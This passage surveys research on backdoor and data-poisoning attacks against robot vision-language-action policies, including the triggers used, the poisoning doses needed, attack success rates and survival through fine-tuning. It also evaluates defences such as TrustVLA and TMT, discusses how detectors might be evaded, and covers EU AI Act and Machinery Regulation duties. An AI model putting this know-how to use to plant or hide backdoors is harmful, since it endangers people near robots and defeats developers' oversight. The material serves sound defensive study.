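*DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker who can alter a small share of the fine-tuning data but knows nothing about the model's internal workings. The attacker wants the robot to open its gripper when a mark appears in the camera image. In simulation, it was enough to poison 0.31% of 432 demonstrations, or about one. The robot then let go within 0.05 seconds in 98.7% of the trials in which it had lifted the object. When the mark was absent, it kept 99% of its normal success rate.

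Such a small amount of poisoned data can work partly because nearly all the recordings that contain the mark come from the attacker, as with the yellow sticker. Each episode also contains many training examples. These demonstrations averaged about 123 time steps, and the poisoning affected roughly half of those steps, so one poisoned episode gave the policy about 60 examples of opening the gripper.

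A cue word was much less reliable than a mark at this dose, working 31% of the time on average over three training runs. The reported spread is so wide that the attack must have worked in one run and hardly at all in the other two. This is a reason to be careful with Bühler and Schutera's single-episode result, which also used a cue word and came from one training run.

The dropping attack was far weaker on a real arm. With 4% of the data poisoned, it succeeded in 20% of 200 trials. A likely reason is that the trigger shifts within the image as the robot and its camera move. In simulation, moving the trigger from the corner of the image to the centre cut the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 0.5%.

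Contributed recordings can also teach a robot a complete task. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, call their version GoBA. Operators recorded demonstrations in which a simulated robot ignored its instruction, picked up an object that served as the trigger, and put it somewhere else. The team mixed these with clean demonstrations of ten LIBERO tasks, 50 for each task:

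- When 10% of the demonstrations were malicious, the robot completed the attacker's task in 84.9% of trials with the trigger.
- At 2%, or one malicious demonstration per task, it did so in 66.5%.
- At 1%, when only half the tasks had a malicious demonstration, it did so in 22.9%.

If the attack had worked 66.5% of the time in the poisoned half and never in the other half, the last figure would be 33%. The lower result fits the team's finding that only the poisoned tasks responded to the trigger. By contrast, Xu and colleagues' dropping attack succeeded 96% of the time on a set of tasks they had not poisoned. It may have transferred so easily because opening a gripper is the same simple movement in any task.

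The attack's success also depended on the model. At the 10% dose, π0 completed the attacker's task in 97.0% of trials on average, and OpenVLA in 58.4%. In a third or more of its trials, OpenVLA's gripper touched the trigger object but then failed to grasp it or put it in the right place. OpenVLA had learned the backdoor but often lacked the skill to carry it out, so a more skilful robot could be easier to exploit.

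### Access to the whole dataset

Someone who stores or distributes a dataset can alter any recording in it, and may be able to poison the dataset without changing any of the recorded actions. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, using a simulated racing game with five possible actions and a trained program as the demonstrator. They added a small mark to some of the images in which the car was accelerating and left every action unchanged, so anyone checking whether the driving was sensible would find nothing wrong.

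With 5% of these images marked, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, the policy accelerated about 96% of the time when the mark was present, compared with 31% in a test without marks. Its average score in normal driving was 839, compared with 841 without poisoning, so an ordinary test would not reveal the backdoor.

Raising the dose above 5% added almost nothing. Every marked image in the training data shows the car accelerating, so

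P(accelerate | mark) = 1

however many images have the mark. Extra copies only make the connection easier to learn. Normal driving suffered only when more than about 70 to 80% of the accelerating images had the mark, and it collapsed at 100%. Kalra and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. A simpler explanation is that at 100% the policy had never seen the car accelerate without the mark, so in ordinary driving it had no reason to predict acceleration.

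The harm also depended on when the trigger appeared. The average score fell only from 833 to 795 when the mark appeared at 100 random moments in a drive, but it fell to −4,732 when the attacker chose the 100 moments. Pressing the accelerator on a straight road does little damage, and neither does opening a robot arm's gripper just above the table. Tests that show the trigger at random moments can therefore make a backdoor look much less dangerous than it is. It is uncertain how far the near-total control would carry over to a robot arm, with continuous movements and a much larger network.

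*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the arm's starting pose as the trigger, showing that a trigger does not have to be visible in the camera image. The attacker has the training data but no knowledge of the victim's model. The team used 100 recordings for each of five tasks on a cheap real arm, poisoned 10% of the data, and trained five kinds of policy, including π0 and SmolVLA. When the arm started from the trigger pose, the policies failed in about 90 to 98% of trials. Someone would have to set the pose to use this backdoor, and Guo and colleagues suggest that a maintenance technician could do so.

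Their main comparison gives no failure rate for an unpoisoned robot starting from the same pose, the kind of baseline that was so important for the cue word. A policy trained on 100 recordings might struggle from any unusual starting position. Poisoning probably explains at least part of the result, though, because SmolVLA's average failure rate fell from about 90% to 71% when the team put different actions in the poisoned recordings. The operators in Beijing accidentally created a similar pattern by holding the robot's arms above the prescribed starting position, so an unusual starting pose in a dataset is weak evidence of an attack.

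### Causing failure is easier than taking control

The attacks described so far used different models, amounts of poisoned data and measures of success. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several under common conditions, with 4% of the data poisoned and three VLA models in simulation. BadVLA, an earlier attack that aims only to make the robot fail and requires control over training, had an average success rate of 98 to 100% in triggered trials, depending on the model. The team's own attack, which makes the robot carry out a chosen sequence of actions, succeeded in 58.4% of triggered trials, but in only 28% on the set with the longest tasks.

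These averages are approximate. For π0-fast, a version of π0 that encodes actions differently, the paper gives an average of 48% in one place and 43% in another. Li and colleagues point out that some failures attributed to an attack may come from the model's own limitations.

On a real arm with π0-fast, the targeted attack succeeded half the time, which is close to the robot's success rate of only 60% on ordinary tasks. The paper also reports a 20% success rate for making the robot drop an object, but this is probably the same experiment as Xu and colleagues', since the two teams share most of their members.

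Targeted attacks become much harder when only 1% of the data is poisoned, unless the attacker has more control. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GoBA and the *AttackVLA* team's method at this rate on OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5. Average success ranged from about 8% to 18%, depending on the method and model. The paper's own method reached 75 to 80%, but it assumes an attacker who has full access to the model and runs the fine-tuning.

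Most of the improvement came from adjusting the trigger to suit the model. One set of tests on OpenVLA-OFT allows a comparison of the two advantages, with GoBA as the version that has neither:

| Trigger | Clean and poisoned data update the same weights | Clean and poisoned data update separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Not adjusted to the model | 7.6% (GoBA) | 20.4% |
| Adjusted to the model | 68.8% | 86.4% |

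Ordinary fine-tuning is closer to the setup in the left-hand column, because a buyer who doesn't know which recordings are poisoned can't treat them separately. The 68.8% figure suggests that a contributor who knows which open model a buyer will use could be more dangerous than GoBA's results imply. Huang and colleagues did not test such a contributor, and their version of shared training may differ from how a buyer would train.

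The 8 to 18% success rates also understate the disruption. At a 1% poisoning rate, the two earlier methods made the robots fail their original tasks in 70 to 94% of triggered trials on average, compared with 6 to 32% for unpoisoned models shown the same trigger. In the trials the team examined stage by stage, robots nearly always moved towards the trigger object but failed at a later stage. With GoBA on OpenVLA-OFT, about half of all trials ended between lifting the object and releasing it. If the trigger object were a knife, an attack would count as failed if the robot picked it up and then got stuck.

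Huang and colleagues also tried their method on a real arm with π0.5, using 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks. When the trigger, a blue cup, was present, the robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials (57.5%, 95% confidence interval about 47 to 68%) and failed its original task in 72 of 80. Without the trigger, it completed its original task in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 of 80 for an unpoisoned robot, so testing the finished robot on its normal tasks would not have exposed the attack.

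All these studies measure an attack's success by failed tasks, dropped objects or objects moved to the wrong place. Their results make it plausible that a poisoned robot, like the one with the yellow sticker, could sweep its arm through the space where a person stands, but they do not show how reliably an attacker could cause that.

### Whether a backdoor survives further training

A backdoor could survive fine-tuning on clean recordings because the trigger never appears in them. But fine-tuning changes weights that the backdoor may depend on.

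In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives later fine-tuning. Their attacker controls a model before its release but can't see or influence what users do with it afterward. The team planted backdoors in OpenVLA, then fine-tuned it on clean demonstrations of other LIBERO tasks. With BadNet, a standard poisoning method, fine-tuning removed most of the effect. The robot still completed 88% of its tasks when the trigger was present, compared with 95% for a model that had never contained a backdoor.

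The team's own method, INFUSE, hides the backdoor in parts of the model that fine-tuning barely changes. After the same clean fine-tuning, the robot completed only 3% of its tasks with the trigger present and 95% without it. The paper scores attacks by combining the damage done by the trigger with normal performance without it. On this measure, INFUSE scored 95.3%, compared with 31.7% for BadVLA and 7.8% for BadNet. On real-robot tasks, INFUSE scored 79.8%.

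Clean fine-tuning therefore does not reliably remove a backdoor deliberately built into the model. Huang and colleagues found the same for their attack, whose targeted success fell only from 86.4% to 73.4% after 5,000 further steps on clean data. Normal success also fell by five percentage points, so some of that decline may reflect a general loss of skill.

In both cases the attacker had trained the model. A person who only contributes recordings can't choose which weights store the backdoor, and the BadNet result suggests that a later user could remove much of the backdoor's effect by fine-tuning the model on clean data. The contributor in Bühler and Schutera's experiment didn't face that obstacle, because the poisoned episodes were in the last data the robot learned from. Li and colleagues also saw data poisoning fade. Their targeted attack grew stronger during training on the mixture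 of clean and poisoned data, but weakened if training went on too long.

These experiments also do not show what would happen if poisoned episodes entered a large pretraining set. Bühler and Schutera calculate that 1% of the community data used for SmolVLA would be about 230 episodes. An attacker would need that many if the effect depends on the share of poisoned data, but perhaps only a handful if it depends on the number of poisoned episodes. Three episodes among 22,900 would be 0.013%, a share about 70 times smaller than in their experiment. They cite a study of language models in which 250 poisoned samples were enough to poison models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If robot models behave similarly, adding more clean data will give little protection.

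The share of poisoned episodes can also be misleading when a developer weights datasets unequally. Under π0's weighting, for example, a poisoned recording would do more damage in a small dataset than in a large one.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues describe planting their backdoors during pretraining, but they used a simulated LIBERO dataset. A direct test would add a known number of poisoned episodes to a dataset the size of Open X-Embodiment, train a model on all of it, and check for the backdoor before and after clean fine-tuning. This would require far more computing power than fine-tuning a model for a single task.

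### Poisoning a tool upstream

An attacker can also supply recordings that are safe for a robot to copy and become harmful only when the buyer processes them. Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) studied this with world models, which are learned simulators, in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*. Some world models take an image and a written instruction and generate a video of a robot carrying out the instruction. Another program then estimates the robot's actions, and the video and estimated actions can serve as an extra demonstration.

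The attacker in this study sells teleoperated recordings and can make only subtle changes to the images. The recordings show safe behaviour, and a robot trained directly on them would behave safely. But the changes cause the world model to generate a video of something the buyer didn't request, such as a robot putting a metal fork on a plate that is going into a microwave. A buyer who inspected every purchased recording would find nothing dangerous, because the world model would generate the dangerous demonstrations only later.

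The team attacked Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a publicly available world model, in simulated scenes with nine objects that would be dangerous in the wrong place. They generated 20 videos for each object under each attack condition and checked by eye whether the robot did the dangerous thing. Averaged over the nine objects, the results were:

| Camera position | Attack, vague instruction | Attack, specific instruction | No attack |
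|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly different from the training data | 42% | 26% | 1% |
| Same as in the training data | 15% | 4% | 1% |

The averages combine very different results for individual objects, which ranged from 0% to 100% with the unfamiliar camera position. Buyers can reduce the risk by writing specific instructions, but the attacker chooses the camera position when making the recordings. The attacker also needs full access to the world model. Rathbun and colleagues consider this realistic because training such a model is expensive, so many robot developers will probably use a public one.

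This is only a proof of concept for robots that learn from demonstrations. The team did not train a policy on the generated videos because their quality was too poor. Objects sometimes appeared from nowhere, or the robot grasped them in impossible ways, and the program that estimated the actions did not work well on the new scenes. Better world models would remove these problems for both honest users and attackers.

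The researchers did plant a complete backdoor in a policy trained by reinforcement learning inside another world model, on a simple simulated navigation task. They altered 5% of the starting images. When the trigger was present, the policy moved in the attacker's chosen direction and missed its goal. Without the trigger, it performed as well as unpoisoned policies. These results held on average over five training runs. Poison can therefore pass through a world model into a policy, though this policy learned by trial and error rather than imitation.

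Ordinary simulators could be open to a similar attack. They often calculate contact from a collision mesh, a simplified shape that doesn't appear in the rendered image. If a supplier made a cup's collision mesh slightly wider than the visible cup, a simulated gripper would stop too early, but the demonstration would still look normal. A robot that learned from it might close its gripper too little to hold a real cup, and the simulated video wouldn't show why.

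## Tests of defences against poisoned demonstrations

A developer can defend against poisoned demonstrations before training, during training or while the robot is running. The most detailed tests on robot policies cover the last stage, when the backdoor is already in place.

### Checking recordings before training

Bühler and Schutera, who disabled a robot arm with a few poisoned episodes, argue that open-source robotics should treat where its datasets come from as a primary concern. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) says a provenance record should contain the robot and its sensors, the task conditions, the operator's involvement, any interventions and failures, and known gaps in coverage. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes open-source software that links each admitted recording to its review and each trained policy to its training dataset.

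If a robot sweeps its arm across the table whenever a yellow sticker appears, these links would help a developer find the recordings responsible and every other policy trained on them. They would not reveal the sticker's effect before the robot misbehaved. A digital fingerprint of each file, taken at upload, could reveal that a storage company had later marked the images, as in Kalra and colleagues' attack. It would not detect recordings that were already malicious when a contributor uploaded them.

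Checks for incomplete or corrupted files have the same weakness, because a malicious demonstration can be complete and accurately recorded. Haddadin and colleagues, for example, would admit any episode that meets their data-validity criteria, whether or not the task succeeded, and handle incomplete or corrupted recordings separately.

Ordinary quality filters would probably also miss many attacks, because they screen for clumsiness. Kalra and colleagues marked images without changing any actions, so a filter that scores only motion would score the demonstrations the same as before. The operators in the GoBA attack competently demonstrated the wrong task, so a smoothness filter would have no basis for removing their demonstrations. CUPID scores demonstrations by their effect on test attempts, and a poisoned demonstration should have little effect if the trigger never appears in those attempts.

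Some poisoned demonstrations are easier to find than others. Bühler and Schutera's poisoned episodes hold a single pose, so a simple check for movement would catch them. Xu and colleagues' dropping attack changed the recorded gripper commands, which may then disagree with the gripper's measured position. Bühler and Schutera leave such audits to future work, and leave open how few poisoned episodes an auditor could detect and how that number changes as datasets grow.

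The closest test so far concerns honest mistakes. Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, looked for recordings in which the robot does something sensible but the instruction describes a different task. For each camera and for the joint readings, their program finds the 30 most similar recordings and checks which tasks their labels name. It also measures how close the recording is to the average for each task. The result is a probability pₘ(y) that the recording shows task y, judged from sensor m alone. The program then combines the sensors:

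log p(y) = Σₘ rₘ log pₘ(y) + constant, where rₘ = 1 − H(pₘ) / log C

H is the entropy and C is the number of tasks. With ten tasks, a blocked camera that makes every task look equally likely gets a weight of 0, and a camera that narrows the choice to two equally likely tasks gets 0.7. The program flags a recording if the most probable task differs from the recording's label.

The team gave 30% of the recordings wrong labels. In a set of 2,980 real recordings, the program ranked a mislabelled one as more suspicious than a correctly labelled one 99.9% of the time. It also proposed the right label for 97.9% of the errors it caught.

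GoBA's malicious demonstrations are mismatches of this kind, but the attacker's task would not be on the list of known tasks, and poisoned recordings would make up far less than 30% of the data. Suppose an audit catches all the poisoned recordings and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. In a collection of 22,900 episodes with three poisoned ones, it would flag about 232. A reviewer would have far fewer recordings to watch, but would still have to recognise the three poisoned ones.

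### Limiting one contributor's influence

Giving a contributor's recordings less weight during training does little to stop a robot from learning a trigger that appears only in those recordings. Similarly, recordings of rescues can still teach a robot to recover even when they are given less weight.

Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee instead. *COPA* (2022) presents itself as the first such defence for general offline reinforcement learning, which uses rewards as well as recorded actions. It builds on a method that divides the recordings into groups, trains a separate policy on each group and lets the policies vote on which action to take. Each poisoned recording can change only one vote. If 35 of 50 policies choose one action and 15 choose another, nine poisoned recordings cannot change the outcome.

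A robot developer could put all of a contributor's recordings in one group, giving the contributor one vote however many files they uploaded. Someone could still get more votes by opening more accounts. The groups would also be small, since dividing Bühler and Schutera's 320 clean demonstrations among 50 policies would leave each with six or seven.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use differential privacy, a technique developed to keep a model from revealing whose data it learned from. Their program limits how far any one recording can move the network and adds random noise to the updates. For scores between 0 and b, this guarantees

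J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−ε) [J(clean) − bδ]

Here ε limits how much a given number of poisoned recordings can change the result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 0.69 and δ is negligible, the score can fall by at most half. In the Atari game Freeway, the method guaranteed at least half the score with up to 7% of the recordings (about 70 of 976) poisoned. With one of the learning algorithms, the noise lowered the normal score from 20.1 to about 16 or 17.

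That average covers ordinary runs, in which a backdoor stays hidden. Liu and colleagues also offer a guarantee that the poison has not changed the action chosen for a particular observation, such as an image with the sticker in it. But this guarantee relies on votes among a fixed list of actions, and a robot arm moves continuously. For a simulated running figure with continuous actions, they report only the guarantee on the average score. Nobody appears to have tested either certified method on a robot policy trained by imitation.

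### TrustVLA: finding the part of the image that matters

General-purpose defences have little effect once a poisoned policy is running. Li and colleagues tried several against their own targeted attack on OpenVLA, which succeeded 75% of the time. Adding random noise to the images or slightly changing the instructions had no useful effect. Screening the instructions with a language model lowered the attack's success rate to 55%. Only one defence stopped the attack, a sentence telling the robot to perform only normal tasks, but with it the robot completed no normal tasks either.

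Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, published a defence designed for VLA models in July 2026. It assumes that the user can read the model's internal signals and has some trusted runs, but has never seen the trigger. It works in four steps:

1. At each layer of the network, the program estimates how uncertain the model is about each small patch of the image. It combines these estimates into a risk score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold set on trusted runs.
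2. It looks for patches that receive more attention in the network's late layers than in the network as a whole.
3. It covers small groups of these patches, at most 6% of the image, and recalculates the risk score each time. If covering a group brings the score back to normal, that group is probably the trigger.
4. It fills in the group from the surrounding image and gives the repaired image to the policy. If no group passes the test, the system goes into a fail-safe mode.

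The first step relies on a pattern that Fu and colleagues found in two kinds of poisoned model. They calculate the uncertainty of a patch as

U = V / (E + 2V)

where V is the number of tokens the model can output and E is the total evidence for them. If two patches have evidence of V and 3V, their uncertainties are 0.33 and 0.20. If a trigger multiplies the evidence tenfold everywhere, they become 0.08 and 0.03. The uncertainty is lower and also more uniform, so the contrast between different parts of the scene fades.

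TrustVLA was tested in simulation against BadVLA and INFUSE, two attacks that had cut task success to zero. It detected 3,989 of 4,000 triggered runs and raised no false alarms in 4,000 ordinary ones. With the images repaired, the robots succeeded in 84% to 98% of triggered runs, depending on the attack and the set of tasks.

Fu and colleagues also tested a real robot arm on two tasks, with a purple block as the trigger and 30 trials in each condition. Without the block, the poisoned robot succeeded 17 times on one task and 28 times on the other. With the block present, it succeeded once on each task, and TrustVLA raised those counts to 15 and 24.

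TrustVLA is designed to paint over small visual triggers in the image, so it has nothing to paint over when the trigger is a cue word, as in Bühler and Schutera's attack, or a starting pose, as in Guo and colleagues' attack. BadVLA and INFUSE also require an attacker who controls training, so these results provide little evidence about attacks that only poison the demonstrations.

### TMT: learning what normal signals look like

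*TMT* (October 2026) describes a detector and tests it on BadVLA and on two attacks that need only poisoned data, GoBA and DropVLA. The developer records the suspect policy's internal signals during trusted runs without a trigger, then trains two networks on those signals.

The first network learns what the policy's input normally looks like after the policy has converted the images and instruction into a table of numbers, X. During training, the program mixes X with random noise, and the network f has to predict the noise minus X. Because the noise averages to zero, the best answer for an input without noise is −X. The anomaly score is therefore

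s = ‖X + f(X)‖² / (size of X)

which should be small for familiar inputs. The second network learns how each layer of the policy normally changes the numbers that pass through it, and its score rises when the change is unexpected. TMT raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold.

The researchers trained the detector on three simulated tasks and tested it on others. They also tested their own adaptation of TrustVLA:

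| Attack | Effect of the trigger | Triggered runs TMT detected | TMT false alarms | Triggered runs TrustVLA detected | TrustVLA false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | Robot fails its task | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| GoBA | Robot does the attacker's task | 83% | 8.6% | 18% | 51% |
| DropVLA | Gripper opens | 74% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

TrustVLA matched TMT on BadVLA but failed against the two attacks that need only poisoned data. With GoBA, it raised alarms more often in ordinary runs than in triggered ones. The comparison comes from a competing team, which calls it post hoc, so the choice of settings may have favoured TMT. Even when the developer had trusted runs from every task, TrustVLA detected only 19% of triggered GoBA runs, so unfamiliar tasks are not the main reason it failed. In GoBA, the robot moves competently but with the wrong object, and its internal signals may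 stay fairly normal.

At a false-alarm rate of 8.6%, a robot that does 100 tasks a day would raise about nine false alarms a day. Suppose a trigger appears in one task in 10,000, or once every 100 days. In that time the robot would raise about 860 false alarms and have an 83% chance of detecting the trigger, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be genuine. Staff who had to restart the robot nine times a day would probably start ignoring the alarms. At a rate of 0.6%, the robot would raise a false alarm roughly every other day. The 0% for DropVLA apparently comes from 250 ordinary runs, so the true rate could be as high as about 1%.

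TMT works much better on familiar tasks. With trusted runs from every task, it detected 95% of triggered GoBA runs with 0.6% false alarms, and all triggered DropVLA runs with 1.25% false alarms. An owner could therefore greatly improve the detector by recording trusted runs of each new task before using the robot for it.

TMT's results on unfamiliar tasks also depend on the program having already flagged a suspicious run on a familiar task, because only after that does it choose which pair of neighbouring layers its second network monitors. Without the second network, the detector caught only 0.6% of triggered GoBA runs and 15% of triggered DropVLA runs on unfamiliar tasks, so a robot that first encountered the trigger during an unfamiliar task would have little protection.

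An alarm can also come too late. For DropVLA, the alarm came an average of 5.7 action chunks after the trigger appeared. Xu and colleagues' robot opened its gripper within 0.05 seconds, so a robot carrying a knife could drop it before the alarm.

On a real robot arm running π0.5, TMT detected every triggered GoBA run on two new tasks and raised no false alarms. A much simpler detector that used only the robot's state did equally well, so this test was probably easy.

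### Removing a backdoor

Once a backdoor is detected, the owner needs a way to repair the policy. Fine-tuning on clean demonstrations removes some backdoors but not INFUSE. When Fu and colleagues reset part of the model's weights, BadVLA remained almost fully effective, and INFUSE still cut normal task success by 60% on average.

TMT's researchers tried another method, which trains the poisoned policy to copy itself. They set up two versions of each simulated scene, identical except that one contains the trigger. A frozen copy of the policy, the teacher, sees only the clean version, and the program carries out its actions in both. A second copy, the student, then learns to give the teacher's action for both images:

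loss = ‖student(clean image) − teacher(clean image)‖² + ‖student(triggered image) − teacher(clean image)‖²

The first term preserves the policy's normal skills, and the second teaches it to ignore the trigger. Success with the trigger present rose from almost zero to 92% for BadVLA, 95% for GoBA and 96% for DropVLA. Success without the trigger changed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

A developer must already know what the trigger is, because they have to put it in the second scene. TMT's alarm signals that something is wrong but does not identify the cause. TrustVLA's search could identify a candidate if the trigger is a small visible object and TrustVLA detects that kind of attack, though neither team tested that combination. The loss also does not specifically target a second backdoor with a different trigger. On a real robot, it would be difficult to keep two scenes identical through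 a whole task, so a developer would probably have to paste the trigger into recorded images.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Fu and colleagues ran a small test of TrustVLA against an attacker who adapts to it. While planting the BadVLA backdoor, they added a penalty that pushed the model's internal signals in triggered runs towards those in clean runs. TrustVLA detected all 50 triggered runs at each of two penalty strengths and raised no false alarms.

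Even with 50 detections out of 50, the true detection rate could be as low as about 93%. The test covered one attack on one set of tasks, and the penalty targeted only the risk score, not the search for the trigger. Fu and colleagues exclude adaptive attackers from their robustness claims.

The TMT paper reports no test against an attacker who tries to evade detection. An attacker who controls training could train a copy of the detector and penalise the policy whenever the copy raises an alarm. Someone who only contributes recordings can't shape the policy's internal signals so directly, but could choose a trigger and a movement that resemble ordinary ones. GoBA already comes close to this, although it wasn't designed to avoid either detector.

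### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components. Many robots will not fall directly under this duty, because EU law treats them as machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace risks, says this exempts machinery from the Act's technical duties for high-risk AI.

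The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and requires the machine to collect evidence of interventions in its software. These rules clearly cover tampering with a finished robot's policy, but it is less clear whether they cover demonstrations that were already poisoned when the manufacturer trained the policy.

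The main dates, as they stood in late 2026, are:

- **27 July 2026:** the amendment took effect, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).
- **20 January 2027:** the Machinery Regulation starts to apply, as a document from the Northern Ireland Assembly notes.
- **2 December 2027:** the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to the uses listed in its Annex III. This date and the next come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which its publisher updated in October 2026.
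- **2 August 2028:** the high-risk rules start to apply to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that this leaves workers' protection uncertain. They imagine a forklift that does not brake because its AI fails to recognise a person, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Records of where the training data came from would help show whether the data was at fault.

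Technical standards are also late. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, according to European Parliament Research, they had published one such standard, on quality management for AI providers, and were still working on the rest.
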